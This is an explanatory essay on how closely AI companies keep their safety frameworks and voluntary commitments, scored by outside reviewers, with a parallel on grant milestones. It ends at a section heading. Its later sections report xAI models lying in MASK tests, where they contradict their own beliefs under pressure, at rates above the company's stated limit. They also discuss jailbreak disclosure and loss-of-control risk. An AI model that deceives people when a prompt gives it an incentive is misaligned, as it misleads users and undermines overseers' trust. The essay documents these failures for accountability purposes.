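# Nominal and real compliance with AI safety frameworks and grant milestones

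## What nominal and real compliance mean

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish policies on how they will test their models for severe risks, what safeguards they will apply and when they will stop. Research funders agree on targets and deadlines with the scientists they fund. People outside the work rely on both kinds of commitment. *Nominal compliance* with either means producing the documents or wording it calls for while making the same decisions as one would have without it. *Real compliance* means doing what the commitment requires in a way that serves its stated purpose and can change decisions.

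At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set beforehand. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves much to the company's discretion. A company that wanted to comply only on paper could choose a threshold with no number in it, such as "serious help to attackers". Its own staff could test the model shortly before launch, without trying very hard to draw out what it can do. The company could then assess that the remaining risk was below the threshold, which would allow it to proceed. It could publish a summary and withhold the details as commercially sensitive, which the text allows within limits. If a later model came too close to the threshold, the company could rewrite the threshold and publish its reasons,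 which the text also allows. None of this would delay a launch. A strict reader could object to the vague threshold, because the definitions at the end say it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached it, but nobody is responsible for raising that objection.

### Safety frameworks and grant milestones

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Under most frameworks, if tests find that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing the model or, in the worst cases, before developing it further.

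The research non-profit METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only a few firms had adopted the practice before the Seoul summit made it a general expectation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that all sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, were to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

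A *grant milestone* is a dated result that a grantee agrees to deliver and that the funder uses to judge progress, such as a prototype that passes a set test by month eighteen. A *stretch milestone* is one that the funder and grantee agree to even though both think the grantee will probably miss it. A funder has power over a grantee because it can stop paying, but the public, to whom an AI company addresses its safety framework, usually has nothing comparable to withhold.

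### The five parts of a commitment

A binding commitment has five parts: a trigger, a duty, evidence, a consequence of failure, and a rule on who may revise it. The trigger is the condition, such as a test score or a capability level, that puts the duty into force. METR quotes a sentence from Amazon's framework that contains both a trigger and a duty: when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". A company can make any one of the five parts meaningless without changing the others.

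A company can make a trigger meaningless by wording it so vaguely that no test result could show whether it has been met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. A precise trigger can also be meaningless if the company sets it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Even a well-written trigger may never be met if testing is weak, because a test score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full capabilities. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to do this.

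Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" remove the duty to act, and Stelling and colleagues found them attached to major steps, including pauses in development. Companies also weaken the duty when they promise to *develop* safeguards later instead of naming them now. This looseness has a fair defence, since a company writing today cannot list every protection that a model three years off will need. Microsoft's framework describes its qualitative thresholds as a source of flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young, and Stelling and colleagues allow that discretion may be pragmatic. But loose wording also means that no outsider can say in advance what would count as failing.

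Evidence is weak when the company runs the tests, grades them and writes the summary. Outside auditors help only if they have the expertise and independence to find fault, and the company normally picks them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal audit.

The Seoul text contains no penalty for noncompliance. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the text but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since backed some companies' frameworks with fines. Short of a fine, the consequence that matters is delaying a launch, which somebody must have the authority to do. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%.

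All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Some revisions have weakened commitments without a clear justification, and when a company keeps no log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is adapting its framework or retreating from its commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. The draft was not binding, but the episode still shows how much compliance depends on who writes the framework.

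Grant milestones have the same parts. The date is the trigger, the result is the duty, and a report or demonstration is the evidence. The funder may cut or redirect the money, and programme staff and the grantee can renegotiate. Compliance also becomes nominal in the same ways, when the target is so loose that any report meets it, when the grantee designs and judges its own demonstration, or when the deadline is postponed every time it approaches.

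The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced), with a median of 18%. The benchmark is aspirational, taken from industries with decades of practice, and the scoring involved judgment. More importantly, the benchmark covers only the frameworks' texts. Stelling and colleagues say that a company with careful habits and a thin document will score below one with a detailed document and poor follow-through, and that outsiders cannot tell which is which without independent auditing.

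### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied this gap between document and conduct for half a century under the name *decoupling*. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations build up offices, programmes and procedures that have so little to do with their daily work. They proposed that organisations gain legitimacy from structures that have come to seem like things any proper organisation has. Adopting these structures brings support and resources, whether or not they help the organisation do anything. The standard explanation had been efficiency, on the grounds that formal structure coordinates complicated activity. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such structures myths, meaning that people take them for granted as the rational way to operate.

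The adopted structure then gets in the way of practical work. The organisation could reject the structure and lose the support it brings, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that the structure does not fit, or promise reform, which concedes that its present arrangements are no good. Decoupling lets it avoid all of these by keeping the structure, letting daily work follow practical demands, and keeping the two mostly separate. The organisation makes its goals vague, drops figures on results and turns inspection into a ceremony. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

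They expected this most where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, and they listed research and development units as an example, along with schools and government bureaucracies. AI safety work fits this description fairly well. If a model causes no disaster, nobody can tell from that whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there. Outsiders also help to keep the ceremony going. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments tend to accept credentials at face value, because a stable relationship is easier to maintain than inspections. A ministry that has announced a historic agreement, or a funder that has publicly backed a programme, has some reason not to check compliance too closely.

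The 1977 article presents propositions and illustrations but does not test the theory, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good. They also did not regard the people inside as frauds. Staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and a shared assumption of good faith may be the best way to get that effort.

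Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries the policy out, but the practice does little to achieve the policy's purpose. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies require. It also makes internal structures more complex, keeps organisations in constant reform, and diverts resources from their core goals.

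An AI company shows a policy–practice gap if its framework requires tests before every release and its staff skip them. It shows a means–ends gap if staff run every test carefully but the tests have little bearing on the danger. Such a company might delay a launch over a bad score, in which case its compliance is neither nominal, because a decision changed, nor real, because the delay protected no one. A reviewer who only checks whether staff followed the steps will pass the company. Stricter rules can make this problem worse, because keeping tests fixed and uniform makes them easy to enforce but also slow to adapt when the risk changes.

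Neither gap proves bad intent. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without a plan. An AI company could develop such a gap unintentionally if a policy team drafted the framework, a product team set the launch date, and no one was responsible for coordinating the two. The definition of nominal compliance is therefore based on what happens to decisions and leaves out motive.

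### Breach, failure and revision

Open breach, honest failure and open revision can all resemble nominal compliance from a distance, and they call for different responses.

An open breach is a violation that anyone can see. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), the report on tests and risks that usually accompanies a model, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also list six companies that signed up to the Seoul commitments and had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Nominal compliance is harder to deal with than an open breach because every required item is present.

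Two other signatories fall in between. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether these count as breaches, nominal compliance or reasonable answers depends partly on what the two companies were building, since the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

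Honest failure means that the company or grantee tried to do what it had committed to and fell short. For example, engineers may build and test a safeguard and release the model behind it, only for an attacker to get through in a way nobody had foreseen. An honest failure leaves evidence of effort before the outcome was known and of some change of course afterwards. A nominal complier may well have a document describing such effort and changes, but it hasn't carried them out.

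In an open revision, the company publicly changes the commitment and gives its reasons before a case arises that the old version would have covered. The Seoul text expects such revisions, and forbidding them would be foolish when the science moves so quickly. Timing decides most hard cases. A change log looks the same whether a company raised a threshold because research showed it was badly placed or because last week's model crossed it. To tell which happened, an outsider needs the dates of the tests as well as the date of the revision.

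### Discriminating evidence

Whether compliance is nominal depends on what the company would have decided without the commitment, which no document records. This is hardest to judge when a trigger has never fired, because a company that would have stopped and one that would have carried on behave in the same way until then. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) begins its case for outside review from this uncertainty, stating that it often remains unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks at all.

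Some evidence still bears on the question, and a ratio expresses how much. For a piece of evidence E, compare how probable E is if compliance is real with how probable it is if compliance is nominal:

P(E | real) / P(E | nominal)

This is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that compliance is real after seeing E equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. *Discriminating evidence* has a ratio much greater or much less than 1.

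Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be a real or a nominal complier. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, not measured. If 95% of real compliers and 85% of nominal compliers publish a system card, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and a published card raises the observer's probability of real compliance from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose the observer instead finds a dated record showing that the company delayed a launch because a safeguard had failed its test. If perhaps 30% of real compliers and 3% of nominal ones would have such a record, the ratio is 10, and the probability rises from 50% to about 91%.

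| Evidence (illustrative figures) | P(E given real) | P(E given nominal) | Ratio | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card published | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| No system card | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Dated record of a delay over a failed safeguard | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| No such record | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 42% |

The rows for absent evidence show that a missing card counts quite heavily against a company, although a published one is almost no evidence in its favour. A recorded delay is strong evidence in a company's favour, but its absence lowers the estimate only to 42%, because most real compliers will never have one, either because their safeguards passed or because their triggers never fired. An observer who demanded a delayed launch from every company as proof of sincerity would misjudge seven in ten real compliers.

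The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, so two people who agree about the strength of the evidence can still disagree about the company. Someone who starts out thinking that only one company in five complies in the real sense would put the chance of real compliance at 71% after seeing the delay record and 22% after seeing the system card.

The delay is informative because it costs money that a nominal complier has no reason to spend. Scholars of international relations call such an act a *costly signal*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the concept to AI in 2023 and described four mechanisms. A company or state can tie its hands with a public commitment, sink costs at the start, accept costs that recur later, such as continuing verification, or pay up front for something that may earn its cost back, such as more interpretable models. A published framework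 ties a company's hands only to the extent that someone penalises it for backing down. Continuing outside verification better distinguishes real from nominal compliance, since a nominal complier would have to keep up the pretence at every visit.

Ratios also fall once people know about them. If investors and regulators began to reward delayed launches, a company short of computing power could present an ordinary delay as a safety decision. If the share of nominal compliers with such a record rose from 3% to 15%, the ratio would drop from 10 to 2, and the observer would be only 67% confident that the company's compliance was real. Detailed records protect against this. It is much harder to manufacture a record, written at the time, that names the safeguard, the test it failed and the repair that preceded the launch than it is to manufacture a press statement.

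### Expected misses and broken promises

Both parties sign a stretch milestone believing that the grantee will probably miss it. This need not be bad faith, because a promise invites someone to count on performance, and a funder who puts the chance of success at one in four is not counting on it. If the grantee misses the milestone, it has not broken a promise to the funder.

The public does not know how likely a company is to meet the commitments in its safety framework. If a company announces that a protection will be ready before its models reach a given level of capability, but its engineers privately think this unlikely, the company gives readers a false assurance on the day of publication. The assurance remains false even if the protection happens to be ready in time.

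A grant team can be expected to miss a target because the target is sincerely ambitious. The team plans towards it and might reach two thirds of it, and the funder uses the shortfall to decide whether to continue, change direction or stop. How much the funder can learn from the miss depends on how likely it thought success was beforehand. But the same target, with the same date and the same miss, can also be in the contract only because contracts have milestones. Nobody plans towards it, and nobody would have acted differently if the team had hit it. In that case both sides have consented to nominal compliance, and the funder plays the role that Meyer and Rowan gave to the accrediting agency.

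A missed milestone may mean that the grantee took a sensible gamble or that the funder never meant to use the target. The best evidence of which is not the milestone's wording or the miss itself, but whether the parties recorded how likely they thought success was when they signed, whether they agreed on a lower level that would still count as useful, and whether money or staff moved afterwards. Third parties need that record most, because a legislator or donor who reads only the contract knows the target but not the odds.

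## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from outside

In July 2023, two months before the first company published a safety framework, seven AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Because the commitments and some of the companies' later actions are public, outsiders have tried to score the actions against the commitments. Their results differ a good deal, largely because they accept different kinds of evidence.

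### The eight commitments

The companies agreed to test new models by *red-teaming*, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave, and to share what they learn about dangers with governments and one another. They agreed to protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, and publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses. The last two commitments are looser. The companies would prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and support the use of AI against problems like climate change and cancer.

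In July 2023 the commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so a small developer's next model could be covered even if it was far weaker than GPT-4. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intend to keep their promises until regulation covers substantially the same issues. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and assigned no one to check compliance.

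### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into thirty indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the text, which made 480 decisions across the companies. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. The scorers read model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The cutoff was 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship on that date, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

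Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Each score is a yes or no, and about half of the final scores are 1s, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which is fair, because people could easily disagree about what proves that a company has been "advancing privacy".

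The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
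| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The headline average for model weights is 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies on zero. The detailed results give an average of 22.9%, with ten companies on zero, because they count Palantir as 100% instead of zero. The scorers gave Palantir full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that would earn a point for guarding their weights.

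Default points also explain the 92% score for marking AI-generated content. Eight companies received all four points because their flagship models produce no sound or images. Half of Palantir's fourteen points came from defaults of one kind or the other. Across all the companies, defaults made up 36 of the 256 points. Leaving those questions out lowers the overall score only from 53% to about 50%, though some individual scores change much more.

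The 34% average for rewarding outside reports has a different problem. The White House text lets a company either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses, or add its AI systems to a bounty programme it already runs, but the scorers made each option a separate indicator. Google got 50% for extending its existing programme to generative AI, although that satisfies the commitment as written. If either option earned the full point, eight of the sixteen companies would pass and the average would be 50%.

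Other judgment calls could also have gone the other way. Amazon got no point for supporting work on society's greatest challenges, because its services to drug developers were commercial. But Palantir got that point for a partnership in which an energy company, Tree Energy Solutions, uses its software. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research by developing its Preparedness Framework, so a policy document counted as evidence that it had kept a promise to do research.

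The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself earned two of the thirty points, because the scorers accepted it as evidence that companies share information with each other, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also outscored the September group, 69.0% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. Alternatively, large developers with policy departments may simply publish more, and these scores cannot separate the two explanations.

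### Scoring a single promise

To protect their model weights, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice when an employee may be about to steal or leak the weights. The scorers asked whether each company had such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that an insider risk programme exists. Meta had written that it intended to introduce insider threat detection, but got 0 because it gave no evidence that it had. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce offer related services to customers but do not clearly disclose that they use them to protect their own models, so they also got 0. OpenAI's entry reads "No evidence found", and it got 0 too. Palantir got its point by default.

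The point for having an insider threat programme is worth a third of the score for protecting weights and a thirtieth of the total. If OpenAI had published a sentence saying it had such a programme, its score for protecting weights would have risen from 67% to 100% and its overall score from 83.3% to 86.7%. OpenAI may well have had one already. The scorers had no way to inspect Anthropic's programme, and their criterion left out the requirement that it be "robust", which is the hardest part of the promise to keep.

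### Silence and breach

A company could fairly object that only the commitment on public reporting requires it to publish an account of what it did, and only seven of the thirty indicators belong to that commitment. For most of the others, a zero may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. A company can have good reasons not to disclose. A detailed account of how it guards its weights would help a thief, and it may not be free to release what it has shared with a government.

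Wang and colleagues concede all of this but argue that accountability includes disclosure, because the companies made these promises in public, many have endorsed transparency, and one stated aim of the commitments was to earn the public's trust. They add that companies could probably disclose more without harming their security, since for every question about model weights at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Relying on companies' own publications is also fair in that each company can raise its score by publishing more.

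This is a good argument that companies *should* disclose, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a company broke a commitment, and the 53% doesn't mean that companies kept half their promises. How much silence tells us depends on the commitment. A bounty only works if people know about it, so a company that offers one has every reason to advertise it, and silence strongly suggests that there is no bounty. Silence about an insider threat programme is weak evidence, because a company has much less reason to mention even a very good one.

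Asking the companies helps a little. Wang and colleagues recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote to the seven original signatories for *MIT Technology Review* a year after they signed, and six replied. She found signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and fewer on information sharing and outside reporting. But companies' replies tend to be general. Amazon told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, that it continued to invest in safety in line with the commitments and had tested its Nova models extensively in-house across a range of threats. The scorers had already given Amazon the point for internal red-teaming. They withheld the point for covering every listed risk because they found no evidence that Amazon tested for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use. They also withheld the point for reporting adversarial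 test results because Amazon had described its methods but not its findings.

Scoring companies only on what they publish can also inflate their scores. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, based on its system card for o1 and its network of outside testers. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The allegation concerns a different model and may be one-sided, but the scoring rules would have excluded it even if it were true and about o1.

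### Sending test reports

In February 2024, ten months before that cut-off, a researcher acting in a personal capacity looked up how each signatory received reports of security holes and of *model vulnerabilities*, such as tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and then submitted test reports to see whether the process worked. The researcher judged the companies against the White House commitments and similar promises that some of them had made to the UK government. Apple had not yet signed, and Google DeepMind had a separate entry from Google.

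Google and Nvidia scored 20 out of 20, while Stability AI scored 1. The average was about 11. A company could have earned 17 points, enough for a place in the top five, by listing an email address and answering the messages it received. Every company had a press contact that took only minutes to find, so all of them were evidently able to publish a contact address.

Set beside the later scores for rewarding outside reports, these produce quite a different ranking.

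| Company | Reporting channels tested, February 2024 | Published rewards for reports, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20/20 | 50% |
| Nvidia | 20/20 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18/20 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13/20 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12/20 | 100% |
| Stability AI | 1/20 | 0% |

Nvidia had an exceptionally clear way to report a model vulnerability, but the later scorers found no reward for doing so. OpenAI advertised bounties but scored only 12 out of 20 for its reporting process. Both sets of scores can be right, because a company can offer a bounty without having a good reporting process, and some companies changed their arrangements in the ten months between the two scorings. Still, the published bounties alone were a poor guide to which companies were likely to handle a report well.

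The test reports are better evidence of conduct than any policy page, because a company that promises an open channel without running one will fail the test. But they measured each company's conduct at a single past moment, so the scores don't show how any of these companies handles a report today.

Later evidence suggests that the underlying problem persisted after the scoring. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors, a much wider group than the White House signatories, and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A test that checks only for a prompt reply would also miss what happens after the reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release and has contacts at others. Yet he reports in *AI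 Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Scoring the promises themselves

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI assessed how much companies' safety frameworks commit them to. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each of the 780 grades comes with a quotation from the framework, the scorers' reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with a grade can see the basis for it.

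The scheme centres on two measurements. One tracks the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and the other tracks the strength of the protection. A good framework states in advance how strong the protection must be once the danger reaches a given level, and requires the company to pause if the protection falls short. The company should also explain why that much protection leaves an acceptable level of risk. The twelve frameworks were weak on several of the inputs this requires. Most scored near zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. For the danger of losing control of a model, they typically offered research directions instead of safeguards.

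Anthropic's 34%, the top score on SaferAI's 65 criteria, cannot be compared with the 80% it earned on the White House commitments. The White House indicators cover things that companies had already agreed to do, while many of SaferAI's criteria go beyond what any AI company has promised. An imaginary framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each SaferAI criterion would score 54%, three times the actual median of 18%. Combining the best scores on the White House indicators in the same way gives 97%, because at least one company earned the point on 29 of the 30.

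The 54% is probably more useful for judging companies, because a competitor has already put each of its components in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scores 75% and the median company 20%. Governance is also where AI companies could most easily borrow from other industries, so the youth of the science is a weaker excuse there than in risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality. A company could raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, without running any more tests.

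### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey in which companies could describe their internal practices. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators across the six areas. Seven specialists then gave each company a letter grade in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

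In the Future of Life Institute's table, no company got above a C+. Anthropic earned that grade with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which concerns the control of systems that could threaten humanity, was a D+.

Small movements in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 points below the 2.3 boundary. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one notch higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed.

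The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The weakening of these promises is the finding most relevant to compliance, and it does not depend on the grades. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies which measure risk relative to their rivals could all lower their standards together. Reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts, and Axios covered the retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

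A company that weakens a promise has not necessarily broken it, and an index of this kind does not establish whether a model was already close to the old threshold when the company revised it. A low grade is not evidence of nominal compliance either. DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones, so its F reflects how little it has promised as well as how little it does. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has no published framework but still got a D- for safety frameworks, mainly because of Chinese government rules. The scores are also a limited guide for buyers, since eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

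### What outsiders can and cannot detect

Outside scoring works best when the promise concerns something public. Anyone can establish, without the company's cooperation, that it released a model without the report it had promised, deleted a threshold from its framework or left a reporting address unanswered. If such a finding is wrong, the company can usually refute it by pointing to the page that was said to be missing. The retreat from pause commitments is among the firmest findings in any of these exercises because anyone can read both the old and the new wording.

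When a commitment concerns conduct inside a company, its score mostly measures how much the company has chosen to publish. That can be useful, because outsiders can ask about what the company has left out without explanation. But the score cannot show whether an insider threat programme would catch anyone, or whether a red team had enough time.

The hardest question to answer is whether a commitment changed anything. All sixteen signatories earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for doing so. A developer selling a new model would publish its test results even if it had never dealt with the White House. The 53% average therefore includes both what companies did because of the commitments and what they would have done anyway, and changing the indicators' weights will not separate the two. Wang and colleagues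 suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently as a result. But a company that complied only nominally could write that report too, and checking it would require dated plans, test results and launch decisions from before and after the signing. Only a reviewer with access to the company's internal records could see those.

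## xAI's honesty limit and Google's duty to re-test

A numerical trigger makes it much easier for outsiders to tell whether a company kept a commitment. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed not to deploy any model that lied at least half the time on a particular test. Google's framework uses a verbal trigger instead, requiring the company to re-evaluate a model when an update makes it materially better. Critics have accused both companies of ignoring these rules. Outsiders can check the accusation against xAI using just two of the company's own documents, but they can't check the one against Google without information that only Google has.

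### A late framework

xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which gave it until the February 2025 summit in France to publish a framework. That month xAI (2025) put out a draft that covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. The deadline of 10 May passed without one, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported. In July the company released its new flagship, Grok 4, again without any safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 both carry the date 20 August 2025, more than three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the summit.

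In the August framework, xAI (2025) made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" its criterion for deploying a system, and this was its only numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model. A separate limit required models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Near the end, xAI allows that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, such as giving trusted defenders a model that would be dangerous in the hands of hackers.

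### What MASK measures

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) sets out the procedure. The tester first puts the model in a scenario where it has an incentive to lie. A prompt might, for example, cast it as the press officer of a company with a faulty product and have a journalist ask whether the product is safe. The tester then asks about the same fact in an independent scenario, to find out what the model believes, and compares the answers. Over the 1,000 questions, the dishonesty rate is

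P(lie) = (questions where the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them) / (all questions)

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie). It can be higher than the share of honest answers because evasive answers, and answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief, don't count as lies. A model could pass by evading every question. It could also pass while being wrong about everything, since the test compares its statements with its beliefs, not with the facts.

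A model that misreports what it believes is harder to supervise, which is why xAI lists the test under loss of control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that meeting xAI's thresholds would be little evidence of safety. Lying for a fictional employer because a prompt encourages it is very different from deceiving one's developers to escape their control. If AI Lab Watch is right, even perfect compliance with the limit would have left a means–ends gap.

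### The coding model

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model that writes software. This rate counts lies using the same formula as above, and it is almost 22 percentage points over the limit, far more than chance variation on 1,000 questions could explain.

Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. In the card, xAI made a slightly different claim: it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It did not mention the limit. It also suggested that its safety training might have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer any request that does not show a clear intent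 to do something prohibited.

This defence has some merit. xAI ran MASK without the software tools the model normally uses, so the score applies to a use the company expected to be uncommon. But in the same card, xAI acknowledges that customers can use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 evaluations. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts by itself than when it only talks.

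AI Lab Watch pointed out that the limit has no exception for particular uses. xAI could have invoked the framework's passage about benefits outweighing risks, which mentions types of release, but the card contains no such argument. So xAI released a model that failed its stated criterion. It is a little less certain that xAI broke the framework as a whole, because the framework lets it waive the limit whenever it expects enough benefit, which makes the limit a weak commitment.

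*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, a press report by Drew, includes a complaint that xAI was trying to violate its policy quietly. The complaint is half right. xAI published the score itself, and outsiders could hardly have made the accusation otherwise, but it left out the limit readers needed to interpret the score.

Another release, Grok 4 Fast, seems to have exceeded the limit soon afterwards. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. Microsoft presents reasoning and honesty prompts as the remedy, so a customer who switches reasoning off is left with a model over the limit.

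### A score of 49%

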